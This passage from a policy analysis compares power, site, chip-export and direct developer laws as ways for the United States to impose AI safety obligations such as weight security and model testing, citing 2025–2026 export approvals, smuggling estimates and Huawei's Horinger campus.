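This firm should accept even if security costs $5.7 billion, the highest of the earlier estimates. But the table probably overstates the offer's value. A firm with its own plant saves on electricity bills, and a firm on the grid may have to pay for new generation anyway, as companies promised in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. If those costs cancel out, the on-site plant is only $2.4 billion worse than a free connection. In that case, the firm should still accept a $600 million security program but refuse one that costs $2.8 billion, the middle estimate.

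A condition on grid access would therefore most influence firms that lack the money or experience to build a power plant. Leading AI developers mostly have both, or can rent from someone who does.

Under a uniform national duty, every developer would have to run the same security program wherever it built, so the $600 million would be part of the cost of every domestic option and would no longer affect the choice between them. The firm with turbines and the firm in the queue would both have to pay, and neither could avoid the cost by using an old building or moving to another state. Moving abroad wouldn't help either if the law also covered American companies' foreign data centers.

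A company could still break the law, so the penalty would have to exceed what the company saved by breaking it. A fine of $100,000 a day, the minimum in Senator Warner's Secure AI Act for refusing access to a model, adds up to $36.5 million a year. A company could pay that for 16 years before spending as much as the security program costs.

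## Do power and sites give as much leverage as chips?

Developers can avoid conditions on land and power fairly easily, so a government might do better to attach safety obligations to AI chips, which are much easier to control than electricity. The United States already requires a license to export advanced AI chips, or the tools to make them, to certain countries. But these export controls have almost no effect on how American companies secure and test their models at home.

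### Why chips are easier to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make computing hardware a good target for regulation. It is detectable, because frontier training takes thousands of chips in a large, power-hungry data center. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a chip, whereas almost anyone can copy an algorithm. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. And a few companies dominate its supply chain. The paper rates computing hardware "high" on all four properties, unlike data, algorithms or talent.

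Sites do at least as well as chips on detectability. A single AI server fits in a crate, and what gives a large cluster away is mostly its building, cooling equipment and power supply. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts. That would include the 30-to-45-megawatt sites that could have trained most of the Claude models released in 2026. Chips are harder to locate. In the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but had found the buildings that housed only 15% of them. (Its map of data centers has grown a lot since.)

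Electricity is also easy to measure, but it is a rough guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. It could do this because analysts know roughly which chips OpenAI uses. Without that knowledge, the error can be large. A megawatt of Nvidia's B200s, at 2 kilowatts per chip, supplies as much computing as about 1,250 H100s, while a megawatt at one of Huawei's main data centers supplies as much as fewer than 500.

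Electricity is harder to withhold than chips, and its supply is less concentrated. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced AI chips, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. The United States, by contrast, has roughly 3,000 electric utilities. Each has a lot of leverage over a developer that has already bought land in its territory, but very little over one that is still choosing a site or can generate its own power.

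Three more tests matter for safety obligations: whether substitutes exist, whether control lasts after the first approval, and whose behavior it can change.

| Test | Chips under export controls | Grid power and private sites | Federal sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High in large clusters, low for single servers | High above about 10 megawatts | High |
| Excludable | High, though smuggling and rental weaken it | Low to medium | High |
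| Quantifiable | High | High for power, medium for computing | High for power; the lease can require chip counts |
| Concentrated supply | Very high | Low, until the developer commits to a site | High, but with about 4% of planned US capacity |
| Few substitutes | Yes, for now | No | No |
| Lasts after approval | Partly; the seller can't recall a chip, but buyers need new ones every few years | Weakly; cutting the power is possible but drastic | Yes, if the lease provides for it |
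| Whose behavior it reaches | Foreign buyers, and companies building abroad | Companies building in the United States | Companies that choose to sign a lease |

### What the United States lets China buy

In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its export policy on H200-class chips, from Nvidia's older Hopper generation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for licenses to China with case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the volume shipped to US customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain restricted.

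Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to a House committee (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, reportedly pushed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections (Stanciuc, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, 2026).

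Few of these chips have arrived. Kessler told Congress in July that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Deliveries picked up in August, but Beijing was issuing import licenses case by case, and most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, those sales come to about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. By the summer, both Chinese and US policy were limiting legal sales.

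The department then tightened the rules for everyone else. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US-headquartered buyers. They also need one to send chips anywhere in the world if they know a data center will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

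The threshold for "significant" shows how precise a rule based on chips can be. It is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At 1 kilowatt each, 760 H100s draw less than 1 megawatt, about one sixty-fifth of FERC's 50-megawatt threshold for a large load. The rule also adds together data centers that share work over a network, so a company can't avoid it by splitting its chips between several buildings. A utility commission could also count linked data centers together, but it probably couldn't set a threshold as low as 1 megawatt, because thousands of ordinary customers draw that much.

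However, the rule depends on what the exporter knows, and an exporter may know very little about a chip it sold a year ago. Ansari points out that export controls rely on verifying where chips go and who uses them after the sale, but provide no way to do it. Nvidia has developed its own detection tool, Fleet Intelligence. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed requiring location checks for exported chips.

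### How many chips get through anyway?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony (Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

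Senators asked repeatedly about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a timeline. In October 2023 the Commerce Department blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, Megaspeed's owner transferred it to a new Singaporean entity, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash but later bought billions of dollars of chips. Its suppliers needed no license because it was formally Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and investigators have not yet established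 how many went to China.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is public trade data. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so the gap reflects servers that reached China through other countries. Some are ordinary servers that anyone may sell, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of roughly $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

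If the estimate is right, smuggling has been a serious failure of chip export controls. At 1 kilowatt per H100, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the computing power of all of Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, sold by the end of March 2026. But SemiAnalysis sells data on this market, and much of its evidence is private, so the figure is best treated as rough.

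The export rules leave a gap inside the United States. Chinese companies can legally buy AI chips there without a license, and Nanos and colleagues add that they can build American data centers and use them from abroad. Site conditions could help with this. Oak Ridge's rules on foreign ownership would keep such a company off that site, and the Texas law on foreign access to the grid might do the same for a large part of the country if the legislature extends it to data centers.

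### Ample power, few chips

Apart from cases like that, American site and grid conditions give no leverage over Chinese developers. China also seems to have plenty of electricity but too few good chips, the opposite of the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's vast power construction program as a way to narrow the gap.

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much the chip shortage matters. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on its buildings. They worked out how much power the computers inside could draw from how much heat the units could remove. Four finished buildings could support 286 megawatts. Only three were running, and not every rack was full, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*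 puts the operating total at 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 (Tennessee) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Huawei | SpaceX |
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 (90% range: 36,000 to 141,000) | About 1.1 million |
| Share of Colossus 2 | 7% (3% to 12% across that range) | 100% |

Only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but Colossus 2 has about 14 times its computing capacity. Horinger's weaker chips explain part of the gap. If Huawei could fill the same 170 megawatts with B200s, Horinger would have about 210,000 H100-equivalents, 2.6 times as many as now.

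China's shortage of chips matters more than its supply of power. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March, each worth about 0.76 of an H100. A single campus holding all of them would have only about 60% of Colossus 2's computing capacity and, at Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, would draw 1.4 gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's existing data centers of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. Many of those buildings couldn't cool AI chips, but getting 1.4 gigawatts of electricity is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

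Export controls explain much of this shortage. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects this constraint to ease by 2028 as Chinese companies make more memory, but calculates that even if Huawei then smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The controls should therefore keep working for at least a few more years, unless the United States relaxes them or smuggling of finished chips grows.

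American site conditions can still affect China in one important way, by making model weights harder to steal. Chip controls complement this by limiting how many copies of a stolen model China could run, but they can't prevent all the harm from a theft because a single copy needs little hardware. An SL5 enclave might prevent the theft itself, but it wouldn't affect models that Chinese companies train themselves.

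Chip controls also make domestic safety obligations easier to defend. Senator Warner objected to a data center moratorium because it would let China move faster, and opponents raise the same objection to almost any duty that slows American developers. The objection is weaker while China can't get enough chips to take advantage of the delay.

### Chips for Gulf data centers

The United States has combined the two levers in the Persian Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, each for up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, though the department published few details.

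In effect, these were safety obligations on sites outside the United States. Washington could withhold the export license, and it could check compliance at the data center. It needed both, because the United States has no zoning or utility powers in Abu Dhabi, and an export license without conditions would not restrict who may enter the building.

The amounts also left the department with leverage over later purchases. If each GB300 counts as one B300-class chip, or 2.5 H100-equivalents, each company could buy about 87,500 H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than Horinger has, but the chips would need only about 70 megawatts. The campus that the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced for Abu Dhabi in May 2025 is meant to reach 5 gigawatts, so the approval for G42 would fill less than 2% of it. If G42 breached its terms, the department could hold up later licenses without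 switching anything off. A federal lease would have to be deliberately written to release capacity in stages to give the government the same option.

The Biden administration had wanted to do something similar worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to let destinations and companies have large clusters of advanced chips if they accepted "certain safety and security mitigations", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, including controls on exporting model weights. But the November rule restored license requirements for a group of countries that includes the Gulf states, so the department can keep negotiating terms there case by case.

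Gulf-style conditions have their own problems. Inspectors need the host government's cooperation, and the terms may protect chips from diversion to China better than they protect models from theft. The department also wants American companies to win these contracts, so it may overlook a breach to save a sale. The approvals required security and reporting, but no announced term required companies to let CAISI test models. A license could probably require testing for national-security risks, because export control law gives the department broad discretion over terms that protect national security. That requirement would need to bind the AI developer using the chips, and the developer may be an American tenant of the Gulf company.

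### How each lever has worked in practice

Chip controls have a mixed record, though their design looks strong. Since October 2022, they have helped put Nvidia far ahead of China's leading chip designer. In that time, officials have also tightened the rules, written and then abandoned a worldwide licensing system, approved hundreds of thousands of H200-class chips for China, and tightened the rules again. Congress may soon make some of the limits harder to reverse. McGuire expects it to pass three measures by the end of 2026, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would ban exports of an important type of ASML machine.

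Site and grid conditions have no comparable record on AI safety. Biden's order never led to a lease, Oak Ridge has security terms but no tenant, and no utility is known to have required developers to protect model weights or test models as a condition of connection. Such conditions have a good record on bills and reliability, as AEP Ohio's tariff shows, so developers will evidently accept costly terms when a regulator has the authority and a reason to insist.

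A chip control that some buyers evade is more useful for slowing a foreign rival than a site condition that nobody has tried. But chip controls have done very little to change what American developers do, because Congress and the Commerce Department haven't designed them for that purpose.

### Is energy the better lever at home?

The best case for energy as leverage is that a US developer nearly always needs public permission to build, but needs no export license to buy chips for use at home. The developer is most willing to bargain while it waits for that permission. Officials can then inspect the site for decades, whereas a chip can be resold or shipped elsewhere. Public opinion also helps, because a local politician may gain votes by rejecting an unpopular project.

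This argument is strongest for physical security at new campuses. It is much weaker for testing or for reports on training, because a company can train its models in an existing building.

Threatening to deny power is also less credible than threatening to deny chips. Denying chips to China hurts a rival, so the threat is fairly believable, although the H200 approvals show that presidents sometimes prefer the sales. But an American AI company denied power is one the government wants to win. Federal agencies have spent the past two years trying to connect data centers faster, so developers can reasonably expect a federal official who threatens to withhold a connection over a missed model test to back down.

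Control over electricity is also split among many bodies, most of which have no legal power to impose duties about AI, while a single Commerce Department bureau runs chip controls and deals with a handful of chip designers and manufacturers. Energy is the better domestic lever only because no law requires a license or registration for large domestic purchases of AI chips. Congress could pass such a law to enforce safety obligations, and it would reach old buildings, off-grid campuses and sites of a few megawatts, which conditions on new land and power mostly miss.

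Both levers will weaken as developers need less computing for a given result. Sastry and colleagues warned about this in 2024, and about the danger from specialized models that never needed much computing. A chip-based rule should last longer than a megawatt threshold because it can still work at a few hundred chips, a scale too small for the threshold to be useful. But its advantage depends on a concentrated supply chain, which Ansari warns may not last long enough for the most ambitious controls. Tamper-resistant meters built into chips, for example, could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread.

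### A law on developers instead

A direct law could require the company that trains a frontier model to protect it, report on it and submit it for testing, wherever the chips are and however they get their power. The European Union's AI Act already does part of this by requiring developers of models it presumes to pose systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents. If Congress passed a strong law of this kind, there would be little reason to put model testing in a lease or to have utility commissions set AI safety conditions.

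But regulators still have to find violations. Sastry and colleagues argue that they can't wait until a company deploys a model, because thieves can run stolen copies on modest hardware and a dangerous model may cause harm inside the company before release. Regulators need to know about models during development, and computing is probably the easiest input to track. According to Ansari, neither the European Union nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the training figures companies report. Chip sales, cloud billing records, site inspections and electricity meters could all help.

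President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety used this combination. It required developers to report large training runs and companies to report very large computing clusters. The cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision at which operations are counted. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which would have been harder to do with a statute.

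Even if a domestic law regulated AI developers directly, chip controls would still be needed for developers outside its reach. It could cover a Chinese company that sells its models to American customers, but not one that trains a model for the Chinese military or publishes weights from Beijing. The law would replace site and grid conditions as the main source of safety obligations, though those conditions would still be useful for building security and for checking what companies report.
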